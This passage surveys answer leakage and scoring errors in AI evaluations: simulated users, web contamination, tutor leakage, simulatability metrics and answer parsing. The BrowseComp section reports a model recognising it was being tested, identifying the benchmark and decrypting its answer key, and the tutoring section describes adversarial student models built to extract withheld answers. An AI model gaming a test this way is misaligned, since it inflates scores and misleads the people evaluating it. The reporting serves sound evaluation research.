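A programmer normally runs code, reads the error and tries again, so a coding test that lets a model do the same measures a useful skill. The error feedback becomes a leak when someone takes the score as a measure of what the model could do unaided.

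### Simulated users that say too much

A simulated user is harder to check than an error message because it writes new text in every run. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for customer-service agents, reports the most detailed published error rates for simulated users. Two annotators checked each conversation for turns in which the simulated user broke its guidelines, departed from its instructions, misused its tools or continued the conversation unnaturally. GPT-4.1 played both the user and the agent.

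| Domain | Conversations | Any error | Critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

These figures cover errors of every kind, and Barres and colleagues list no category for giving away too much. In the airline and retail conversations, the simulated user's errors were mostly breaking turn-taking rules, leaving out a requirement or inventing a detail. In all eight telecom errors, the simulated user ended the conversation too early.

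The critical errors are even less informative about leaks. An error counts as critical only if it prevents the agent from completing the task, whereas a leak makes the task easier, so annotators would have to class a leaked answer as benign, along with harmless slips. A low critical error rate shows that the simulated user rarely makes agents fail unfairly, but the user could still help them often.

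Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to tighter constraints. The telecom user has a mock phone and reports what its tools return, such as whether airplane mode is on, so it relies less on long written instructions. The drop in total errors from 40% to 16% is probably real. Critical errors fell only from six conversations to three, which is too few to show an improvement.

Later benchmarks also limit what the simulated user knows or may say. The safest approach is to withhold the answer from it. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant can infer a person's preferences from past chats and orders. The simulated user never sees those preferences and gives vague replies, such as "whatever" or "you decide", if the assistant asks about them. It accepts or rejects a recommendation only on conditions stated in its instructions, such as size or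 price, and doesn't explain a rejection. An assistant therefore can't discover that someone wants sugar-free coffee by offering one drink after another.

Some tasks in the benchmark require the assistant to ask the user a question. In one, a user who likes strong coffee in the morning but can tolerate only low-caffeine coffee in the afternoon asks for a coffee before a meeting. The assistant can find the preference in the chat history, but it has to ask when the meeting is. For these tasks, Chen and colleagues write the permitted answer in advance, so the simulated user can reveal the time without revealing the preference.

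The restrictions make the test cleaner but less realistic. A real customer who got the wrong coffee would probably say what was wrong with it, and a good assistant would use that information. The scores are therefore better evidence of how well a model infers preferences from past behaviour than of how well it would serve a talkative customer.

A test can't withhold the answer when the model is supposed to get it from the user. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) has agents carry out errands across simulated versions of services such as email, calendars and spreadsheets. In one task, the user asks the agent to record a customer's order for bread rolls and croissants but doesn't give the quantities. The simulated user has a short list of hidden facts, here 6 rolls and 24 croissants, and reveals them when the agent asks. It declines questions about anything else, so the agent can't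 use it to avoid looking things up in the services. The simulated user sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls or the services' records.

One exception could let the agent get missing information without asking for it. If the agent states a wrong value while there is still time to change it, the simulated user may correct it. An agent that announced "one of each" could therefore learn the right quantities without noticing that it lacked them. Real users also make such corrections, but because of them a success doesn't always show that the agent recognised what was missing.

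Yang and colleagues had reviewers audit 100 conversations in which the simulated user had replied at least once, and the reviewers found no problem in 97 (95% confidence interval 91.5% to 99.0%). In one of the three failures, the simulated user corrected the agent after the agent had already sent a message, which is the closest of the three to a leak. In another, it left out a requested constraint, and in the third, it approved a second message when the goal called for only one. This audit is much better evidence that leaks were rare than a count of critical errors, because the reviewers checked whether the simulated user disclosed information as its rules required.

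Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, warn that many simulated users are "unwitting oracles" that reveal later states or outcomes of a conversation. Their benchmark covers customer support at a fictional bank, where agents have to find the relevant policies among roughly 700 documents. Rules make some of the simulated user's statements depend on what the agent has done. In one task, the user waits until the agent has frozen all three cards before revealing that a lost debit card has turned up in a jacket pocket.

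In another task, a customer wants to close a credit card because of its annual fee. The agent is supposed to find a policy that lets it waive the fee for long-standing customers. The simulated user has instructions to accept a waiver if the agent offers one, but never to ask for one, because the customer doesn't know that it exists. This safeguard is weaker than the one in *VitaBench 2.0*, because the answer is in the simulated user's prompt and only an instruction stops the simulated user from revealing it.

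Shi and colleagues had annotators review two conversations for each of the 97 tasks and found critical user errors in 4 of the 194. These were again errors that could make a correct agent fail, so the count doesn't include leaks. After the main experiments, they also reviewed all the trajectories for shortcuts that let agents succeed without proper reasoning over the documents.

The average success rate fell to about 2% when agents had no access to the documents. This shows that agents need the documents, but it is only weak evidence against leaks from the simulated user. Many tasks require tools whose names appear only in the documents, such as "open_bank_account_4821", so an agent without the documents would fail those tasks even if the user had told it exactly which account to open.

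### Answers on the web

An agent that can search the web may find the benchmark's own answers there. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels. At the lowest level, search results include URLs that contain the benchmark's name or a question's identifier. At the next, the agent finds context for the question, such as the article the question is based on. At the highest, it finds a page with both the question and the reference answer, and only has to copy the answer.

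Only the highest level clearly discloses the full answer. A web address containing the benchmark's name may reveal nothing about the answer, but it shows that the agent is close to material that could. The source article is harder to classify. The paper counts it as contamination because it narrows the search and lets the agent skip some of the intended reasoning. But if a test is meant to measure how well an agent finds obscure information, finding the right article may be what the agent is supposed to do.

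Anthropic corrected for such leaks in its results on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions for web-browsing agents. The results appeared in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report that accompanied the model's release in 2026. In a setup where several agents worked together, an improved detection process flagged 11 questions that the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions. The model still got 8 of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

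pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, a summary of the company's account, reports that most of the 11 cases involved ordinary public material, such as papers and blog posts containing answers. In two, the model suspected that it was taking a test, identified the benchmark and decrypted its answer key. Encryption did not protect the answers because the means of decrypting them was also public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that in one run the model first checked 122 questions from another benchmark and ruled it out.

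The company handled leaks differently in the single-agent setup. The new detection process found three leaks that the old one had missed, and the company marked those answers wrong without a rerun, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Marking all 11 multi-agent cases wrong in the same way would have lowered the multi-agent score to about 85.9% and reduced its lead from 2.8 points to 2.2.

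Rerunning the questions is fairer to the model, because a model that found a leaked answer might also have been able to find it properly. But a rerun introduces chance. Every flagged answer had counted as correct, so new runs could lower the score but not raise it. A model that gets about 87% of such questions right could easily miss one or two of 11 even if no leak had helped it the first time, so the leaks may not explain all three lost answers.

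Both corrections are tiny, but they cover only the leaks the company detected. It rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration, so the other single-agent scores may still include leaked answers.

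## Masking leaked answers and adjusting scores for them

A harness has to find a leaked answer before it can mask it or adjust the score. The method that takes the least compute is a string match, like the scan in the recipe study. It gives the same result every time, but it can flag an unrelated number, and in the snowball problem it would miss "five hours". Another method is to use a judge model, a language model that checks a message against the reference answer to see whether the message gives it away. A judge can recognise "five hours", but it takes more compute and also makes mistakes.

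Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, combine a digit match with a judge. They tested AI tutors that had the solution to a maths problem and instructions not to reveal it, while another model played a student trying to get it. After every turn, the digit match flagged any message containing the answer, and the judge decided whether the flagged message really leaked it. The judge removed false alarms but checked only flagged messages, so an answer written as "five hours" would escape both checks. The judge's average agreement with two human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88 on 30 student messages and 0.81 on 30 tutor messages. The researchers had revised the judge's instructions until agreement was high, and it is unclear whether they then tested it on new examples.

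### Finding the leak point

Some remedies also depend on where the leak occurred. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed a way to locate it in *Reasoning that Travels*, which studies how much a weaker model gains from reading a stronger model's reasoning trace (the working a model writes before its final answer). They split each trace into ten segments of roughly equal length and gave the weaker model the first segment, then the first two, and so on up to the whole trace. The leak point is the earliest segment by which the full correct answer has appeared explicitly in the trace.

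The researchers used a string match to find the leak point for AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers. They used a judge model for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles whose answer is a filled-in table. They told the judge not to solve the problem, infer an unstated answer or piece one together from separate steps. If a statement of the answer ran across two segments, the leak was counted in the later one. The researchers checked 50 MMLU-Pro examples and 50 ZebraLogic examples by hand and agreed with the judge every time, although the true error rate could still be as high as about 7%.

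When the weaker model had to answer an AIME question immediately, 94.5% of its first correct answers came at or after the leak point, so it was mostly copying. When it could continue the reasoning before answering, 88.1% came before the leak point, so it usually wasn't copying.

Both figures are approximate. An AIME answer such as 12 can appear as an intermediate value long before the trace reaches its conclusion. That would place the leak point too early, making the 94.5% too high and the 88.1% too low. But the 88.1% may also include problems that the weaker models could have solved unaided, since they got between 16% and 46% of the questions right on their own.

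A rule that checks only for the full answer also misses partial leaks. On ZebraLogic, 40.1% of first correct answers under the answer-immediately condition came before the full solution had appeared. The judge also checked each cell of the table separately and found that, on average, the trace had already stated 82.8% of the cells by the time the weaker model first got a puzzle right, so the early correct answers may not reflect the model's own reasoning.

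### Redacting, cutting and stopping

Once a harness has found a leaked answer, it can redact the words that reveal it and let the conversation continue. Suppose the simulated user says, "2 melt every 15 minutes, so he'll need 5 hours." Redacting the whole message also removes the melting rate, which the model needs to solve the problem. Redacting only the second half keeps the rate, but the model may already have replied "Yes, 5 hours", which would leave the answer in the prompt. The harness therefore has to discard and regenerate every reply after the leak.

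Another option, which needs no new replies, is to cut the transcript just before the leak and mark what remains. This discards any answer the model would have reached later by itself, so a model that asks three questions before answering is penalised more than one that guesses on its first turn. The cut can also remove too much. If the trace is split into ten segments, dropping the one that contains the leak removes about a tenth of the trace, and most of the removed text may be harmless. The remaining segments may still contain most of the answer, as they often did on ZebraLogic.

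A harness that checks for leaks during the run can end the conversation at the first one. This stops the leak from affecting later turns and saves the compute needed to run them. The harness still needs a rule for whether to pass, fail or exclude the conversation, and it has to record which side leaked.

In the tutoring study by Zhao and colleagues, the choice of simulated student strongly affected who revealed the answer. When Qwen2.5-32B tutored an ordinary model prompted to act as a difficult student, the tutor revealed the answer in only 4% of conversations. The student stated it in 75%, usually because it had followed the hints and solved the problem. With a student model fine-tuned to keep pressing for the answer, the same tutor revealed it in 70% of conversations and the student stated it in 3%. The 4% figure is therefore poor evidence that the tutor could withhold the answer. With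 the ordinary student, a harness that stopped at the first leak by either side and reported only the tutor's leaks would have made this tutor look safe.

### Withholding a reply before release

A harness can also check a draft reply before anyone sees it. Zhao and colleagues tested one defence in which a judge reads the tutor's draft and another model rewrites it if it leaks the answer. Against the fine-tuned student, this reduced leakage from 70% to 4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 82% to 61% for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The study appears to use the same judge to screen drafts and to count leaks. If so, a leak the judge can't recognise would reach the student without being counted in the leak rate.

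Checking one reply at a time also misses answers that a tutor reveals over several replies. Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026), in *Leaks by Installments*, describe an earlier system by Nizam Kadir that compares the whole conversation with a reference solution before releasing each reply. It can catch hints that add up to an answer within one conversation, but a student can get around this by starting a new conversation, or by asking for a worked solution to the same problem with different numbers, which the system allows.

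Their own system keeps a ledger for each student across conversations. It represents the solution to a problem as a graph, in which each step has a result and a type of operation, such as multiplication. The ledger records the results that the tutor has disclosed (D), the types of operation it has demonstrated in worked solutions (M) and the steps that the student has completed alone (S). Before releasing a reply, the system adds the reply's contents to D and M and works out the set C of steps that the student could then derive:

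C = D ∪ {v : type(v) ∈ M, and every step that v depends on is in C}

With V as the set of all steps and τ as a disclosure budget, it releases the reply only if

final answer ∉ C, and |C \ S| / |V \ S| ≤ τ

If the reply fails either condition, the student gets a guiding question instead.

The snowball problem has three steps: 8 snowballs melt each hour, Jay gains 12 an hour, and he needs 5 hours. If τ is 0.5 and the tutor has already disclosed the 8, a reply that disclosed the 12 would bring the total to two steps out of three, so the system would withhold it. If the student had instead worked out the 8 alone, that step would no longer count, and the reply would disclose one of the two remaining steps, which is within the budget. The system would also withhold a worked solution to a snowball problem with different numbers, because it would demonstrate all three operations and the student could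 then derive the final answer.

The researchers first tested the ledger in a simulation with 3,000 generated problems and no language model acting as the tutor. Leakage through worked solutions with new numbers fell from 100% to 10.6%. Leakage through requests for one step per session fell to 24.6%, from 33.8% under a check that reset each session. Simulated honest students still completed 94.0% to 99.5% of problems. Much of the protection came from a rule that loosens the matching criteria after each refusal, because students with twelve attempts could usually find a request that the matcher missed. Without that rule, 27.1% of the requests for worked solutions succeeded.

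They then ran two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, as tutors on 60 problems. In each cell below, the first leak rate is for Qwen2.5-3B and the second is for Phi-3.5-mini.

| What the student asks for | No check | Check each reply | Check each session | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer, with a pretext | 67%, 75% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| One step per session | 43%, 100% | 9%, 21% | 6%, 7% | 6%, 7% |
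| A worked solution with new numbers | 58%, 100% | 58%, 100% | 58%, 100% | 8%, 18% |

With real models, the ledger did better than the session check only on worked solutions. The remaining leaks came largely from the parser, a language model that identifies the operations in each problem. In an earlier run with a weaker parser, the system failed to match 43% of the renumbered problems given to Phi-3.5-mini, and 43% leaked. With a better parser, both figures fell to 18%.

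The system never matched two different problems by mistake, but all 60 came from only six templates. In real homework, many unrelated problems share a sequence such as multiply, multiply, add, so false matches could be more common.

Honest students completed 98% of problems with the ledger in place, but these scripted students asked only for hints and help with single steps. They never asked for a worked example, the kind of help that the ledger is most likely to block, so the result doesn't show how much the ledger would hinder students who do. A student who studies a worked example and then solves a homework problem that has different numbers has arguably learned the method, so some teachers wouldn't call this a leak.

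### Reporting leakage beside the outcome

A harness can report the leak rate alongside the main score instead of removing leaks. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) does this for tutors trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and gets a numerical reward for each attempt. A simulated student tries each maths problem before and after a conversation with the tutor, and the rise in its success rate is the student gain. A judge model separately decides whether the tutor gave away the solution.

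During training, the tutor's reward was the student's success rate after the conversation, minus a penalty λ if judges rejected the teaching, for example because the tutor had leaked the answer. With λ at zero, leaking the answer carried no penalty.

| Tutor | Student gain (points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
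| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 | 4.3 | 0.9% |

The tutor trained without a penalty gave away the solution in nine out of ten conversations, yet it beats GPT-4o when scored only on student gain. The student takes its second test with the conversation still in its prompt, so it can copy the answer. LearnLM 2.0, a Google model built for teaching, almost never leaks the solution but helps this student very little.

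Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 removed nearly three-quarters of the leaks but reduced gain by only about 5 points, so perhaps most of the gain didn't depend on being told the solution. However, the researchers observed that tutors with low penalties sometimes reduced the problem to a fragment such as "2+3=?", which the judge may not count as giving away the solution. The lower leak rate could hide a shift from full to partial leaks. A delayed test on new problems would give better evidence of learning, but the study had none, and it used no human students.

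The leak rate also depends on the student. Zhao and colleagues tested a tutor from this project, TutorRL-7B, on different problems with students trying to extract the answer. It leaked in 17% of conversations with an ordinary prompted student and 83% with the fine-tuned student, about the same as the 82% for untrained Qwen2.5-7B. Training with cooperative students apparently did little to keep the tutor from leaking answers to a determined one.

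### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Reporting a leak rate alongside a gain doesn't show how much of the gain came from the leaks. One attempt to separate out that share comes from research on explanations of model behaviour, which uses the concept of simulatability, the degree to which an observer can predict a model's outputs. An observer who reads a useful explanation should predict the output correctly more often than one who sees only the question. But an explanation ending "so the answer is B" would also help the observer, simply by stating the output.

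Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, use a language model as the observer. It predicts each output from the question and explanation together, from the question alone and from the explanation alone. Let x be the question, e the explanation and ŷ the model's output. Write 1[ŷ | x, e] for a value of 1 if the observer predicts ŷ correctly from x and e, and 0 otherwise. For each example i,

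gainᵢ = 1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ, eᵢ] − 1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ]

An explanation counts as leaking if 1[ŷᵢ | eᵢ] = 1, meaning that the observer can predict the output from the explanation alone. With LAS₁ as the average gain over the leaking explanations and LAS₀ as the average over the others, the leakage-adjusted score is

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

For example, if 80 leaking explanations have an average gain of 35 points and 20 non-leaking ones have an average gain of 5, the raw average is (80 × 35 + 20 × 5) / 100 = 29 points. The adjusted score weights the two groups equally, so the larger one doesn't dominate, and comes to (35 + 5) / 2 = 20. This matters because human explanations usually leak too. Hase and colleagues estimate that they leaked about 85% of the time on a set of commonsense questions and 97% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

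Adjusting for leaked answers can reverse a ranking. On the commonsense questions, the observer predicted 92.3% of outputs correctly with one model's explanations and 90.1% with human ones. After the adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3 and the human ones 14.7.

However, averaging the groups doesn't remove the effect of leaks. In the invented case, the leaking explanations still contribute 17.5 of the 20 points. If their whole gain came from copying, the better estimate would be 5. The non-leaking group may also contain leaks. When the researchers played the observer on 600 examples, they could predict the output from the explanation alone in 87 of the 214 cases that the model had classed as non-leaking. But ignoring the leaking group would discard good explanations too, since a clear account of the reasons often makes the conclusion obvious. The score is most useful when reported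 with both group averages.

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, prevent leaks by never showing explanations during the test. A student model trains on examples of another model's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predicts that model's outputs on new examples from the input alone. This blocks even a coded leak, such as an explanation that highlights the first word whenever the output is negative and the second whenever it is positive.

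The result then depends on how the student learns from explanations. With 600 training examples of film reviews and human explanations, one training method raised accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%, while another left it at 75.2%. The design also tests whether explanations teach a student to predict future outputs, not whether an explanation helps someone understand the case in front of them.

Another response is to mask the answer labels. An observer asked to predict how a classifier will label a biography may work out the person's job from the text without using the explanation. Replacing "surgeon" and "dentist" with "Class_0" and "Class_1" is meant to prevent this. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested masking with a deliberately empty explanation that only named the predicted class. This explanation reveals that Class_0 means "surgeon" but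 nothing about how the classifier works. With masked labels, it beat every concept-based explanation method they tested.

Masking the class names in the explanations wouldn't fully prevent the leak, because words such as "teeth" and "dentistry" reveal the same mapping. Poché and colleagues recommend including the empty explanation as a baseline in every such test. If a method can't beat this baseline, a high score is weak evidence that the method explains anything. For a test conversation, a similar control would be a run in which the simulated user states the answer, which would show how much a full leak raises the score.

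### Masking the model's own earlier replies

Harnesses can also hide a model's earlier replies from it, to keep its past errors out of later prompts rather than to mask leaks. The user's messages stay intact, so any answer the user has leaked remains in the conversation.

*The Cost of Conversation* (Suresh, Sonale et al., 2026) tested this on questions about short videos, with clues arriving one per turn and only the final reply counting. Deleting the earlier replies before the model wrote its final one raised accuracy by 2.4 to 12.1 points across six models. Deletion also shifts the position of everything that follows, which could itself affect a model, so the paper also tested five open-weight models with the replies hidden and the remaining text kept in its original positions. The gains were almost the same, at 2.2 to 12.6 points.

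Masking doesn't always restore single-turn performance. InternVL3.5-14B scored 57.0% when it got all the clues at once, 40.2% over several turns and 52.8% with its replies masked, so masking recovered three-quarters of the loss. For LLaVA-Video-7B, the scores were 31.3%, 22.4% and 24.6%, so masking recovered only a quarter.

Replacing a model's earlier replies with filler text can distort its score in a new way. When every earlier reply became "Noted.", four of the six models improved, but Kimi-VL-A3B fell from 20.8% to 7.9%. On 2,126 of the 3,218 questions, it copied "Noted." as its final answer. A reader who saw only the lower score might conclude that the model had needed its earlier replies.

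Li and colleagues similarly replaced earlier replies with "Acknowledged" in 2,973 text conversations from their rerun of the sharded tasks. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, but tool-calling scores rose by 22.3 points and code scores fell by 13.3, probably because the earlier replies contained drafts of the program. On tasks scored as right or wrong, masking turned 303 of 595 failures into passes and 195 of 1,329 passes into failures.

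Some of those results would have changed on any rerun. As a control, Li and colleagues took 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B and regenerated the final reply both with and without the original history. Masking scored 35.8 points higher than rerunning with the original history, so chance can't explain the whole effect. But all 40 were conversations in which the model had done worse over several turns than in one, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about typical conversations.

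The replays also kept the user's messages exactly as recorded, so a user who had answered the model's question about the melting rate would now be replying to "Acknowledged". A live user would probably have written something else, and the experiment can't measure how that would have changed the outcome.

Masking earlier replies changes what the test measures. An unmasked conversation tests whether a model can combine facts from several messages and recover from its own wrong guesses. Masking removes most of the need to recover, and sometimes removes useful work too, so a higher masked score doesn't mean that the unmasked score was wrong. A company should use the unmasked score if its product sends the full chat history back to the model, and the masked score if its product drops the model's old replies.

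## Replies in the wrong format

A model can work out the right answer and still score zero if the harness can't find it in the reply. Most test prompts specify a fixed format, such as a last line reading "Final answer: C". Format compliance is the share of replies that follow the requested format. In a conversation, the format instruction may be several turns back by the time the model gives its final answer.

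A reply can fail in three ways. It can give the right answer in the wrong form, such as an option's text instead of its letter. It can give several conflicting answers. Or it can give no answer. A better parser can recover the answer in the first case but not in the last.

Replies that contain conflicting answers are harder to classify. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni et al., 2025) quotes a reply to a question about where most Venus figurines, a type of prehistoric statue, have been found. The model's reasoning settled on Europe, option A, but its last line was "Answer: B. Africa". A parser extracts B and marks the reply wrong. The study's annotators were told to label such replies as having no valid answer. Raw accuracy is the same either way, but answered-only accuracy is higher if the reply counts as a non-answer.

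### One reply, five readings

The reference answer to the snowball problem is 5 hours. Suppose a model replies: "Answer: 3 hours. Wait, 2 melt every 15 minutes, so he gains only 12 an hour. Answer: 5 hours. If he starts at 2 pm, he'll be ready by 7 pm."

| Extraction rule (invented reply) | What it finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Strict pattern: a number after "####" | Nothing | Wrong |
| Flexible pattern: the last number in the reply | 7 | Wrong |
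| First answer: the first number after "Answer:" | 3 | Wrong |
| Last answer: the last number after "Answer:" | 5 | Right |
| Judge model that reads the whole reply | 5 | Right |

The last-answer rule works here because the model corrected itself. The rule would have failed if the model had ended with "If nothing melted, the correct Answer: 3 hours", though a judge would probably have understood that remark.

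Even carefully written solutions can contain several marked answers. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) studied how well a model's mathematical reasoning holds up after further training. The scorer took the model's last boxed answer (a box is a common way to mark a final result in mathematics) and treated an unclosed box as no answer. While choosing training problems, Sheikh discarded 2,614, about 6% of those with a single whole number as their answer, because their worked solutions boxed several different answers. The first and last boxes in such a solution can give different answers even when the solution contains no mistake.

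### The strict and flexible filters for GSM8K

The snowball problem comes from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The LM Evaluation Harness computes two GSM8K scores from the same replies, one with a strict filter and one with a flexible filter. The strict filter accepts only a number that follows four hash marks, the notation in the dataset's own solutions. In a variant of the task for step-by-step reasoning, the number must follow "The answer is" instead. The flexible filter takes the last number in the reply. The strict filter makes sense when the prompt includes worked examples that use the hash marks, but a chat model that has seen no examples is unlikely to write them.

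Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, applied both filters to five open-weight models that reason at length before answering. They also wrote a broader rule that looks for phrases such as "the answer is" or "should be the answer". In a separate condition, they prompted the models to use a specific format and extracted the answer from that format. The table gives GSM8K scores for four of the models.

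| Extraction rule | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | 3.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Flexible filter | 33.3% | 19.3% | 69.2% | 85.1% |
| Broader phrases | 89.6% | 91.9% | 63.1% | 83.4% |
| Format requested in the prompt | 93.5% | 88.6% | 54.8% | 85.8% |

The strict scores are unlikely to mislead anyone, because nobody would believe that these models can solve only 3% of school maths problems. The flexible scores are more likely to mislead because they look plausible. R1-Qwen3-8B is 52 points ahead of Qwen3-32B on the flexible scores, but 6 points behind when the broader phrases are used.

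The Qwen3 models may have done so badly because the flexible filter can mistake dollar signs for the last number in a reply. Since many answers are sums of money, its pattern accepts any run of two or more digits, commas, full stops and dollar signs. That includes the two dollar signs that can close an equation in LaTeX, a typesetting language models often use for equations. Jo and colleagues show Qwen3-32B writing in this style on another test, though they don't say how often it did so on GSM8K.

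Extraction also changed the rankings on MMLU, where the answer is only a letter. The three Qwen3 models ranked 8B, 32B, 14B with a strict rule and 14B, 32B, 8B with the broader phrases. A reader comparing two published MMLU scores would need to know the extraction rule as well as the prompt, and Jo and colleagues note that developers often don't fully disclose the rule.

### How often parsing fails

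The most extensive measurements come from Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*. They ran 36 open-weight models, with between 135 million and 70 billion parameters, on 15 tests and asked the models to end each reply with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. They used a large judge model that could see the reference answer to determine which replies were actually correct. It agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 labels.

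The table shows how often the pattern found no answer. MATH is a set of competition problems, harder than those in GSM8K.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 3B | 47.4% | 1.3% | 20.2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 16.1% | 1.2% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 6.0% | 25.4% | 92.1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 14.5% | 18.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.3% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.0% | 2.0% | 34.5% |
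| Qwen-3 32B | 4.3% | 0.6% | 6.3% |

Larger models usually complied with the requested format more often, but Llama-3 70B failed to on almost every MATH problem, while the 3B model from the same family failed on a fifth. Some failures on MATH are probably replies that reached the 2,048-token cap, but the cap seems unlikely to explain why the largest Llama did so much worse than the smallest one in the table. Compliance also depends on the task, so a developer can't assume that a model's rate of parsing failures on one benchmark will be the same on another.

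When a harness counts unreadable replies as wrong, a model loses fewer points than its failure rate suggests, because some of those replies would have been wrong anyway. Llama-3 3B lost 14.0 points this way on MMLU-Pro, so only about 30% of its unreadable replies were correct. Llama-3 70B lost 71.5 points on MATH, so about 78% of its unreadable replies were correct.

A harness can also extract an answer but fail to match it with the reference, so a low rate of parsing failures isn't much reassurance. On multiple-choice tests, Qwen-3 32B lost an average of 23.8 points, only 0.5 of them from parsing failures. It fell about 18 places among the 36 models. The pattern captured everything after "Final answer:", so a correct letter followed by the option's text could fail an exact match. Gemma-3 4B rose about 6 places as other models fell, though its average score barely changed.

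The same thing happened on tests that ask for a short passage from a text. Gemma-3 27B had essentially no parsing failures on these, but its measured score was 28.7 points too low. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute many such losses to wordy answers that follow the format but share too few words with the reference answer.

A real loss of ability can also be mistaken for a formatting problem. In one of Sheikh's experiments, a model was first trained on the same 579 worked solutions about eight times each. After a short second round of training on puzzles with bare answers, its accuracy on competition problems fell from 95.4% to 22.5%, and 40.3% of its replies had no boxed answer. Even if every unboxed reply had contained the right answer, its accuracy would have reached only 62.8%. At least 32.6 of the 72.9 percentage points lost therefore came from replies with a boxed answer that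 the scorer marked wrong.

### Numbers in other languages

A harness can also misread a reply that is normal in its language. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) examined MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems translated into ten languages, in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*. They began with a parser from a public Kaggle page. The parser looked for each language's word for "Answer", took the last number after it, deleted any commas and read a full stop as a decimal point.

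A parser that handled "2,000" correctly in English read 2 when a French reply wrote two thousand as "2.000". It also failed to match Bengali numerals, which models often used when answering in Bengali, with reference answers written in the digits 0 to 9.

Peter and colleagues wrote a new parser that takes the last number anywhere in the reply, drops a trailing pair of zeros after a comma or full stop, and converts Bengali numerals. On the original questions, this change alone raised GPT-5's French score from 80.0% to 90.0% and Gemma 3 27B's Bengali score from 45.2% to 86.4%. Both models' English scores stayed the same.

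With the old parser, GPT-5 scored 17.6 points lower on maths in French than in English. The new parser reduced the gap to 7.6 points, and correcting faulty translations and ambiguous questions reduced it further to 1.2 points, a difference of three questions.

Peter and colleagues acknowledge that the new parser isn't a general solution. It would extract 7 from the snowball reply above. It worked on MGSM because these models usually put their answer last and every reference answer is a whole number.

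### Agreement with human readers

Molfese and colleagues tested how much extraction error remains when researchers write their patterns carefully. They tuned 18 patterns to typical replies from eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They also tested xFinder, a family of language models trained to extract the chosen option from a reply. Four annotators then read 1,000 replies to questions from a corrected version of MMLU. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

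| Prompt | Patterns and humans | xFinder (8B) and humans | Between humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a fixed answer format | 0.979 | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Leaves the format open | 0.907 | 0.958 | 0.982 |
| Asks for step-by-step reasoning | 0.843 | 0.897 | 0.970 |

With a fixed format, simple patterns do almost as well as people, so a judge adds little. Both automatic methods get worse when the model reasons before answering, while people still mostly agree with one another. Many current models do this, so the bottom row is probably the most relevant. But the study used small models, and larger ones may follow instructions better.

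Asking for a fixed format makes answers easier to extract but can lower performance. When xFinder extracted the answers, models scored 1.7 points higher on average with an open format than with a fixed one, and 2.5 points higher on science and maths questions. The true difference may be larger, because xFinder makes more mistakes on open replies.

### Judges that solve the problem

An extractor should report the model's answer, right or wrong. But if the extractor is itself a language model and can see the question, it may answer the question instead. Molfese and colleagues tested this with deliberately ambiguous replies that never committed to an option, so the correct output was "No valid answer".

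On one type of ambiguous reply, the 8-billion-parameter xFinder chose an option 58.9% of the time. Of those choices, 68.2% matched the reference answer, far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The extractor was evidently using its own knowledge, which would give the tested model credit for answers that model never gave. On another type, a smaller xFinder with 500 million parameters chose an option 96.9% of the time, but only 23.1% of its choices were right, so it seems to have been guessing. The two extractors agreed with humans about equally well overall, but the larger one's errors would inflate scores more.

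These replies were meant to cause extraction errors, so the error rates on ordinary replies are much lower. Such errors matter most for a model that often gives no clear answer, because its score then depends heavily on which answers the extractor records for it.

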